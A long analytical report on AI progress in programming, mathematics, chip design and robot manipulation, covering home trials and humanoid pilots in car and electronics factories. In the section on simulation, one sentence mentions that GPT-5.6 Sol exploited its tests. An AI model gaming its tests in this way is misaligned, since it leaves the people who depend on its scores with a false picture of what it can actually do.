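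Programmers seem to be getting faster with AI, but the gain has become hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, AI from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models speed developers up materially. However, some developers refused to take part in the follow-up trial or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the follow-up probably underestimated the gain.

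### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics shows what AI software can do when a computer can check the answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem concerns whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

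Automatic checking makes it useful to run many agents on the same problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will produce about ten correct answers, and the chance of getting none is below 1 in 20,000. If a computer can pick out the correct answers, even a very unreliable agent can be used to solve the problem reliably. Without such a check, a person would have to search 10,000 answers for the ten or so that are correct.

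It is unclear how much the agents did alone. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people helped decide which method to try. The agents would still have done a great deal of difficult work, but the result would be weaker evidence that AI can choose a direction for itself.

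### Engineering work in factories

Several kinds of factory work are done mostly on a computer, so AI software can help with them without a robot. Each has a quick first check, but none of these checks is complete.

| Work | What the software produces | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, circuit layouts | Simulated strength, heat or speed | Defects in materials and manufacture |
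| Machine programming | Cutting paths, code for controllers | A simulated run | Worn tools, badly clamped parts |
| Scheduling | The order and timing of jobs | The plan's total time and cost | Breakdowns, late deliveries |
| Simulation | A computer model of the line | Comparison with past output | Conditions the line has never met |
| Fault diagnosis | A likely cause | Comparison with sensor records | Whether the repair will work |

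Companies reported some striking gains in chip design in 2026. OpenAI's models helped AMD improve the design of its next flagship graphics chip by 14% on PPA, a combined measure of power use, performance and area, according to Ferreira (2026) in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. The work reportedly fitted a year of development into less than five months. OpenAI also took its own chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months with the chipmaker Broadcom (OpenAI, 2026). In its account of the first results, OpenAI says its models helped design the chip and get the first samples working, and that newer models are now helping to program it.

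These results come from real products, which makes them more relevant to industry than a test score. But OpenAI sells the models, and it is hard to know how long the same engineers would have taken without them. Chip design is also unusually similar to software development. A faulty chip can cost millions of dollars and delay a product by months, so the industry has spent decades building programs that check designs before manufacturing. An engineer designing a bakery line has far fewer programs for checking the design.

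Better engineering also does more to raise output than to reduce the number of workers needed. An improved chip design makes each chip more useful, but the factory still needs about as many people to make it. If engineers and planners earned a fifth of a factory's wages and AI did all their work for free, four-fifths of the wage bill would remain. AI software would save more if the other factory jobs consist mainly of thinking, as some experts believe, but a person or machine would still have to make repairs after the software found a fault.

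### Why software improves faster than physical work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly and correctly, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. It is harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction. The strongest results in AI software are therefore in the areas that best suit the training method, and other areas may not advance as fast.

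Physical work has additional problems. If a machine needs ten minutes for each attempt at assembling a part, 10,000 attempts take 69 days without a break. The attempts may also use up 10,000 parts, and someone has to reset the station when one goes wrong. More machines would shorten the wait, but each costs money and takes up space.

The main reply is that simulation can replace most of these attempts. A computer that runs 1,000 copies of the task at ten times real speed would finish the same 10,000 attempts in ten minutes. Engineers would then need the real machine only to check the best few results and correct the simulator. This already works well where the physics is well understood, as with the path of a cutting tool through metal of known hardness.

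Simulation works less well where small errors matter, such as when dough sticks or a cable bends. A model trained in simulation can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited its tests, and then fail on the real machine. Finding these mistakes takes physical trials, so simulation reduces the number of slow experiments, but some are still needed. Trials with real objects are also needed to measure how well general AI can control robots outside the simulator.

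## Trials of robots that handle objects

Most robots in recent manipulation trials run on a robot foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. These models suit jobs like folding laundry, where the cloth lies differently each time and a programmed motion would soon fail. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that every leading company working on the hardest tasks in their review used one.

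### How a robot foundation model works

The model takes in the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket", and readings of the robot's joint positions. It then produces a short sequence of movements, often about a second long. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next movements. This loop lets the robot react if the towel slips.

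Many of these models combine two networks. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) interprets the images and the instruction, and a second network with 860 million parameters generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A humanoid must also keep its balance, which takes much faster corrections. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, uses a separate network with only 10 million parameters for this. The network sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

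Training usually includes a lot of imitation. In the standard set-up, which the roboticist Benjie Holson describes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, an operator moves one robot by hand while an identical robot copies it. The model learns from the recording to predict the operator's next movements. This method, called teleoperation, gives precise data, but recording an hour of examples takes at least an hour of someone's work.

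Video of people doing ordinary tasks is much cheaper to collect than robot data, but it does not record joint commands, and a human hand is not shaped like a gripper. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video helped only once a model had trained on enough varied robot data. Simulation works well for balance, and Figure trained its balance network entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Robots can also improve through practice, using the same reinforcement learning that trains AI software. Physical Intelligence used practice to raise the success rate and speed of its π*0.6 model.

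Engineers then usually fine-tune the model, meaning they continue its training on examples of one task. The earlier broad training seems to be worthwhile. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison of a fine-tuned foundation model with models trained on a single task. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the foundation model did at least as well on nearly every task.

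### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks according to the best robot they could find for each.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
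| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Sort packages; fold laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in place or scope | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Pick and place varied goods; navigate underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but ten of the eleven manipulation tasks were still in the laboratory. The closest a robot had come to assembling furniture was at Berkeley, where one held a single type of plank in place while a person did all the screwing. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. One robot had dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin and another had taken a bag out of a building by elevator, but neither had lifted the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut.

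Robots performed much better on the tasks in the middle of the table. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure showed an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages with over 95% accuracy, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

The grades depend heavily on how the review defines each task. Cooking received the lowest grade because the review's definition includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. Watering plants received a higher grade because a robot had done the whole task, although it poured some water on the leaves and floor. The table is therefore better evidence of how much of each task robots have been shown to do than of which jobs they will take over first.

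Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is getting robots to transfer what they learn to new situations. Most robots in their review had trained for one task in one setting, and they found convincing evidence of success in new homes with new objects only for laundry folding and tidying. A factory can avoid part of this problem by keeping its parts and positions the same. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. But if engineers have to retrain a robot for every product, the factory still pays much of the integration cost, and fixed automation will often do the same job better.

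### The Robot Olympics

Holson, who now works at OpenAI, published the 15 tasks of the Robot Olympics in September 2025. He chose tasks that he thought existing methods could not do, although an eight-year-old would find most of them easy. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had done ten of them, or eleven if we count peeling an orange, for which its robot used a tool against the rules. One of the tasks it left out was impossible for its robot because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

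Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72% through each task. Completed attempts count as 100%, so failed attempts must have averaged about 42%. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. This is good evidence that the earlier robot training made the difference.

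Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. To teach the robot to turn a sock inside out, operators recorded 176 successful examples in about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). That is nearly three minutes per example. This effort is easier to justify for a job the robot will do all year than for one a household wants done once. After training, the robot still took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

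In January 2026, after quick success with his first set of tasks, Holson published a harder set, such as hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the harder tasks, though companies may have had other priorities.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran a much better test of transfer in September 2026 with its model Helix 2.5. The company took humanoids to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had them attempt three chores, 140 times each. The chores were putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed. According to 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* ("Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 unfamiliar homes"), Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand and checked that the toys,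 towels and bedding did not appear in the fine-tuning data. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person having to step in for safety.

The robots had already learned the chores from examples in other places, and each chore had its own fine-tuned version of the model. The trial therefore tested transfer to new homes and objects, not to new tasks.

Figure also ran an otherwise identical version of the model that had not trained on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people doing physical tasks.

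| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All attempts | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure rounds the 8% to 9% in its own text. Either way, Index made a very large difference, and the comparison is convincing because nothing else changed. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that no single chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the model probably gained from footage of many other activities. However, Index is so large that 1.9% of it could still be far more footage of one chore than any company has recorded by teleoperation.

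The strict scoring makes the robots look worse at single movements than they are. If the robot had the same chance of success with every toy, a 40% success rate on about 14 toys would mean that it put away each toy about 94% of the time, since

0.94^14 ≈ 0.42.

Without Index, the same calculation gives 81% per toy. Index therefore cut the failure rate per toy about threefold, from about 19% to 6%, while finished attempts rose eightfold. For towels, success per item rose from about 54% to 89%. These numbers are rough, and the true average per item would be lower if some homes were much harder than others.

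The time limits were also generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Four towels could take 12 minutes, which might be fine in a home while the owner is out but would be far too slow for a commercial laundry.

Figure also tested how its models improve with more data. It trained four models on portions of Index, each twice the size of the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure could predict the largest model's error very accurately from the smaller models' results, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested its robots on housework"). This is encouraging for Figure's plan to collect more video, but lower prediction error does not ensure a steady rise in the number of beds the robot successfully makes, because one bad grasp can make a chore fail.

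### Learning a new task from one demonstration

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs" of a model recombining skills to do tasks it wasn't trained on. The model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data.

In August 2026 Generalist, a company that builds models for many kinds of robot, announced GEN-1.5, a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration. A researcher performs a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of simple hand-held grippers. The robot then tries it with the objects in new positions, without further training. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* ("The Gen1.5 model brings important progress") describes a robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed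 the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

Skild AI soon made a similar claim for its model S1, which works from a single video of a task up to ten minutes long. Paxton (2026) explains in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that a demonstration can be a better instruction than a sentence. "Put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, but a demonstration shows both.

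This could help small factories a great deal, because a workshop that changes products every week could show the robot each new job instead of paying an engineer to program it. The saving depends on how much the new job can differ from the training data. Generalist compares a demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that new surroundings are basically a solved problem for his company. He gave an example of a harder change, in which a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles. Understanding AI considers it unclear whether current robots could manage this.

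A system can learn quickly and still be unreliable. GPT-3, the language model to which Generalist compares its result, astonished people, but it averaged only about 45% accuracy after one example and 65% after about 100.

### Reliability over many steps

For simple tasks, reliability has improved quickly. Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, averaged 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous model. But errors accumulate over a long job, as they do along a production line. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. For 50 steps,

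0.99^50 ≈ 0.60 and 0.999^50 ≈ 0.95.

The robot with 99% reliability therefore fails about two jobs in five, and the one with 99.9% fails one in twenty. For comparison, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, on a job that takes very few steps.

The same arithmetic helps to explain a contrast that people often use to show how poorly robots perform outside simulation. Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares this 12% success rate with 89.4% for manipulation in simulation. Simulation probably overstates robots' abilities, but the two figures come from different tasks, and a difference in task length alone could produce a gap this large.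 A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time.

All of this assumes that one error ruins the job, which is often false. A person who drops a towel picks it up again. Suppose the robot notices a share d of its errors and retries the step once, with the same chance of success as before. Its success rate per step then rises to

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

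The table applies this to a job with 50 steps.

| Success per attempt at a step | No recovery | Notices half of its errors | Notices 90% of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 38.3% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

A robot with 99% reliability that notices 90% of its errors therefore finishes the job almost as often as a robot with 99.9% reliability that notices none. Noticing errors may well be easier than making ten times fewer of them. Robots running Helix 2.5 already recover from some errors by stepping back after a bad grasp, changing their stance, or walking round to the other side of the bed. The 56% figure from the 30 homes includes these recoveries, so we can't raise it to account for them.

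Robots can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking an egg or overcooking pasta. Retrying a task also takes time, and on a production line one slow station holds up every station after it. If a loosely fitted connector goes unnoticed, it may cause no trouble until the customer has the product.

Robots also need memory for long jobs. When Understanding AI looked at the problem, Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember up to 15 minutes by compressing what it had seen into text. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, is not worried. He thinks robot companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general AI. This might work for a job with a fixed sequence, but it is harder when the plan has to change during the work, as when a mechanic removes a cover and finds that a different part is broken.

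### Who runs the tests

The companies that build the robots or their models ran most of these trials. Holson chose the tasks for the Robot Olympics, but Physical Intelligence made the attempts and counted the successes. Figure chose its chores, homes and time limits. A company is unlikely to publicise a trial that went badly, though the published results could still be accurate, and Figure's rules were strict.

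Independent tests exist, but they rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough to use. In RoboArena, a community-run service, volunteers compare pairs of models on real robots. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes this kind of tournament as a way to rank models with few expensive trials. The tournament produces Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means that a model should win about 64% of comparisons with the lower-rated model. A model that succeeds 40% of the time can rank first if its rivals succeed 20% of the time.

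Teams have already found ways to game the ratings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators and often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. If they dropped comparisons their own models were losing, their ratings would be too high. A better test for industry would have an outside laboratory choose unfamiliar objects, run several companies' robots on them for a full shift, and publish every failure.

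### Whether robots have enough data

Experts disagree about whether the recent pace can continue. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a lack of data will hold robots back. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that language models train on. He argues that robots need much more data than this because physical work is more complex than language, and that no current source can supply it. He does not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

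Goldberg is right that teleoperation is a slow way to collect data. If 10,000 people each operated robots for 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to record 100,000 years of data. He also says that simulation works for teaching robots to run and do backflips but has not worked for useful tasks with the hands, and that video does not capture people's exact motions.

Training on Index raised success from 8% to 56% in the Helix 2.5 trial, which is evidence against what he says about video. The supply of video is also growing quickly. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people upload 4.9 years of video to the company every day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. The company says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would shorten the time to about seven months.

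Robots may also not need 100,000 years of data. GEN-1 reached 99% on its simple tasks with somewhat more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years of continuous recording, which is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. Hard tasks will need more, but nobody knows how much. A year of reading is also not really comparable with a year of video, which contains far more information per second, much of it repetitive.

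Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. A fleet of 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in a single year. But most of them would repeat the same few jobs, so even that much data could lack variety.

Figure could put this dispute to a good test by repeating the 30-home trial with the same fine-tuning data but a model trained on ten times as much video. If the success rate stayed near 60%, Goldberg's doubts about video would look right. If it rose above 95%, a lack of data would no longer be a good reason to expect slow progress, at least for chores like these.

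### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a different objection to learning from video. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. If he is right, collecting more video would not supply the missing information.

People rely on touch to handle objects, and it is disputed whether robots can make up for its absence with vision. The results of the Robot Olympics are evidence that they can. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter to need force feedback and handling keys to need a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple pincers, as he admits in a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

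Binder cites amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that useful work does not require a human hand. It is weaker evidence that such work does not require touch, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and so has some idea of how hard the hook is gripping.

The robots in the Olympics also failed about half of their attempts, so the results show that robots can sometimes succeed with vision alone, but not that they can work reliably that way. Vision should also work better for some jobs than others. A camera can show peanut butter spreading across bread, but it can't show much when a gripper pushes a connector into a socket deep inside a computer case, where a person would go by feel. Many assembly jobs are like this, so touch may matter more in factories than in kitchens. Figure's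 Helix 02 uses touch readings as well as cameras, so the company evidently thinks touch is useful.

Engineers could help settle this by asking a skilled person to operate the same robot using only its cameras. If the person succeeded reliably where the model failed, the problem would be the model's control of the robot rather than a lack of touch sensing. If the person also failed, engineers could add touch sensors, retrain the model and measure any improvement.

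### Whether general AI could run the robots

Binder's main argument is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which does not depend on robot data. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and he thinks remote work as a whole also requires real-time control and continual learning. A system with these skills would only need a machine to control. Suitable machines have long existed. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today.

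Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do "every remote job" could operate a robot by definition. The argument is informative only if it concerns an AI that can do all the other remote jobs, and then it is much less certain. Skill at desk work may transfer to controlling a robot arm, but this needs evidence, since an engineer can design an excellent bicycle without being able to ride one.

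*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models from Anthropic and other companies on a range of robots in July. In a simulated kitchen, the models controlled a robot arm directly to do tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time, even though the simulator paused while they decided what to do. No model could get a humanoid up off the floor. The models were also too slow to control the legged robots in real time, which requires about 83 decisions a second, because they made fewer than one.

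The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot model, giving it instructions while it moved the arm. The robot model did even better without a supervisor on tasks it already knew. Supervisors helped with tasks it could not do by itself, and the strongest ones made it more capable than it was alone. This looks more like a useful division of labour than general AI replacing robot models.

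Binder could fairly reply that he does not think current systems are AGI, so their failures do not refute him. The trend also supports his view. An overall score across the robots and tasks rose from 0.115 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for its Claude Mythos Preview, and newer general models have appeared since July. Progress was much more uneven when the models controlled the joints directly.

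*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues more cautiously that a better chatbot seldom leads directly to a better robot. Robot companies mostly use small language and vision models, which are already good enough to understand an instruction and recognise a cup. Above some level of capability, however, the most advanced general models might control robots themselves or greatly improve how engineers train robot models. Forecasts that extend today's trends in robot data would then underestimate how fast robots will improve.

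Improving the training seems the more plausible of these routes in the near term, because it is a software problem and AI software is advancing quickly. It also avoids the speed problem, because a slow model can train a fast one. Berman and colleagues gave general models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for legged robots. The best models produced competent controllers, although the task was much simpler than folding a towel.

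The two sides therefore make different predictions for the next few years. If Goldberg or Brooks is right, robots should improve gradually as companies gather data or add sensors, whatever happens to chatbots. If Binder or the Foundation for American Innovation is right, robots should at some point improve sharply after the release of a better general model, with the same hardware and no new robot data. Researchers could check for this by rerunning the kitchen test with every major release. A rise from 5.5% to 90% would be strong evidence that general AI can learn to handle objects without a separate breakthrough in robotics, while a rise to 10% would be weak evidence.

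## Robots at work in factories and warehouses

Factories had 5 million robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, up 11%. Very few factory robots depend on the kind of AI used to fold laundry. Most run fixed automation, so these totals mainly measure how much repetitive work machines do.

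Almost all of the growth was in China, which installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and nearly 60,000 more than the year before. According to The Economist, 542,000 were installed worldwide in 2024, so other countries together installed about a quarter of a million in each year. US installations rose 12% to almost 38,500, while Japan's fell 19% and Germany's 8%. The number of robots in use worldwide rose 9% to 5 million, an increase of about 410,000, so nearly a third of the robots installed worldwide in 2025 replaced old ones.

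The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The implied growth after 2026 is

(806,000 / 655,000)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 7% a year,

which gives a doubling time of about ten years. In January its forecast for 2026 was 619,000, so it has become slightly more optimistic. Nothing in these numbers suggests that factories are about to replace most of their workers. But a count of robots can't register improvements in what each one does. If better software doubled the number of jobs an arm could do, its owner would get more work from it and the count would stay the same.

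### Factories that run without people

Companies have tried to build lights-out factories before, with mixed results. The robots at General Motors' failed Saginaw plant could repeat a motion but could barely sense what was in front of them. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told The Economist that robots designed for one activity left manufacturers "stuck in a moment of time". Such robots are a poor fit for a carmaker, which has to change its models every few years. Robots have since become much easier to reprogram. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, switched some of its robots from fitting the home button to installing microchips.

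Tesla made a similar mistake three decades later with far better machines. In 2017 and 2018 it tried to automate much of the Model 3's final assembly, along with the delivery of parts to the line. Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors that did not work. A robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs struggled to pick up the soft material, and Tesla then found that the car did not need the mats. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his own mistake and that humans were underrated. Tesla built another assembly line in a large tent, where people did most of the work, and reached its target of 5,000 cars a week at the end of June. Robots kept welding the car bodies throughout.

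FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, has used robots to make parts for other robots at its site near Mount Fuji since the early 2000s. It has said that this production can run unattended for up to 30 days. People still design the products, plan the work and repair the machines. Automation is easier for FANUC because it makes a limited range of products, largely from rigid metal parts. It also designs both the products and the equipment that makes them, so its engineers can change a part that a robot has trouble gripping.

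Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 with a planned capacity of 10 million phones a year. The company says the lines run around the clock and it has fully automated the key processes. People may still work on the other processes, and technicians look after the equipment. Suppliers elsewhere make the screens, chips and cameras, so the factory covers only the last stage of making a phone. Automation works here largely because the volume is high. If automating the lines cost an extra $100 million and they ran at full capacity for five years, it would add only $2 to the cost of each phone.

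### Why robots weld cars but people wire them

Robots can do some jobs in a car plant but not others. Welding in the body shop suits them because the stamped metal panels are stiff and almost identical, and a fixture holds them in a known position. Painting suits them too, because the car body's shape and position are known and the robot can follow a programmed path around it. Keeping people out of the paint booth also protects them from harmful fumes and keeps out the dust they bring in.

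A wiring harness is the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts. It can weigh tens of kilograms, and it changes shape when moved. A worker threads it through openings in the body, presses its clips into holes and pushes in dozens of plugs until they click, often by feel because the plug is out of sight. The next car on the line may need a different harness because its buyer chose heated seats. Fitting the interior is awkward for similar reasons. The worker leans through a door opening to fix carpet, roof lining or plastic trim in place, and these parts bend as the worker tries not to scratch anything.

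Chinese carmakers are now testing humanoids in their plants, but IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) ("Xiaomi robot completes its first eight-hour production-line test in a car factory") says humanoids will struggle with wiring harnesses and interiors in the near term. It also reports a prediction that at least one carmaker could automate all of its assembly by 2030.

CATL, the Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is some of the best evidence that robots can handle flexible cables. Rivière and Denain consider it notable because the cables twist and sag, although the sockets are much easier to reach than those inside a computer case. But 99% is still low for a product with many plugs. If a car had 20 such connectors and the robot noticed none of its mistakes, about 18% of cars would have at least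 one bad connection.

Carmakers could also change the car instead of the robot. A shorter wiring harness, or one divided into stiff modules that a machine can pick up, would remove part of the problem without any progress in robot hands. This method works for FANUC, but forecasts based only on robot dexterity leave it out.

### Humanoids on car production lines

Some of the more flexible robots are on sale to any company, while others are covered by agreements that depend on future trials. The table groups them by stage of deployment and by who supplied the evidence.

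| Robot and job | Stage | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 loading metal parts at BMW | Completed pilot | Figure; BMW gives the same totals |
| Xiaomi's humanoids in its car factory | Tests on the line | Xiaomi |
| CATL's humanoids plugging in connectors | In use | CATL |
| AGIBOT's robots on a tablet line | In use on a small scale | AGIBOT and a state broadcaster |
| DYNA's robot folding napkins | 24-hour run | DYNA |
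| Amazon's Vulcan picking and storing goods | In use | Amazon, plus an outside review |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloading boxes | On sale and in use | Outside review and interviews |
| Apptronik's Apollo in GXO warehouses | Plan for up to 1,000 | The two companies |

In Figure's pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the humanoid loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. BMW Group, the customer, gives the same totals. This is useful support, but BMW is also a partner in the project and has its own reasons to present it as a success.

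These totals are small for a car plant. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of work for one robot. Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. The job required the robot to complete a cycle in 84 seconds. The robot may have been fast enough but spent much of the time waiting for the next car, since it contributed to about 30,000 cars, which suggests one cycle per car.

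Figure wanted its robot to load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no human intervention during a shift. It published these targets but not how often the robot met them. This omission is serious because a robot that needs help every ten minutes may take up more of a worker's time than it saves. Figure did disclose that the forearm failed more often than any other part, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

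BMW says the robots went from laboratory training to stable shift work faster than it expected. It chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. We should therefore expect a slower start in places with less automation. The company's next project at Spartanburg is harder. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes a plan for Figure's newer robot to take unsorted parts out of containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order that assembly workers need. BMW also scheduled a pilot in Leipzig from summer 2026, where a wheeled humanoid called AEON would help assemble batteries and make components.

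Xiaomi has been more open than Figure about failures. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line* describes a humanoid that loaded self-tapping nuts for three hours without human control. It kept up with the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per car and got the nuts on both sides right 90.2% of the time. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cars, so it failed on about 14 of them. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, compared the robots to interns, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

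Four months later the success rate on this job had reached 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi says its human workers' rate is one percentage point higher, which means the robot fails twice as often as they do. In an eight-hour shift at the line's fastest pace, the robot would fail on seven or eight cars and a person on about four. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* notes that Xiaomi has not disclosed how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error, or whether people stepped in.

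In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that its robot had worked a full eight-hour shift for the first time, sorting side covers for the console between the front seats. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robot met the day's production needs and corrected its own errors. In July Xiaomi had reported a success rate of about 90% for this kind of sorting, so meeting a full day's needs is probably an improvement. The eight-hour shift is not directly comparable with the three-hour run, because the task and the length both changed.

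Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) ("Xiaomi's humanoid robots now work eight hours straight") reports that two robots covered the shift and that Xiaomi's video leaves it unclear how autonomous they really were. Lu still described the run as a test when Xiaomi presented its quarterly results on November 24, according to 凤凰网's *小米三季度营收1072亿元，汽车业务收入超239亿元、交付超10万辆* (2026) ("Xiaomi's third-quarter revenue reaches 107.2 billion yuan").

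### Electronics lines and warehouses

Electronics factories should be easier for robots than car plants, because the products are small and arrive in trays. AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, has robots working on a tablet production line at the contract manufacturer Longcheer. AGIBOT reported in an April 2026 statement carried by AAP that the robots had an output of up to 310 units an hour and a success rate above 99.9%, with less than 4% of production lost to downtime over more than 140 hours. It also said that fitting them into the line took no more than 36 hours. If that is typical, it would remove much of the integration cost.

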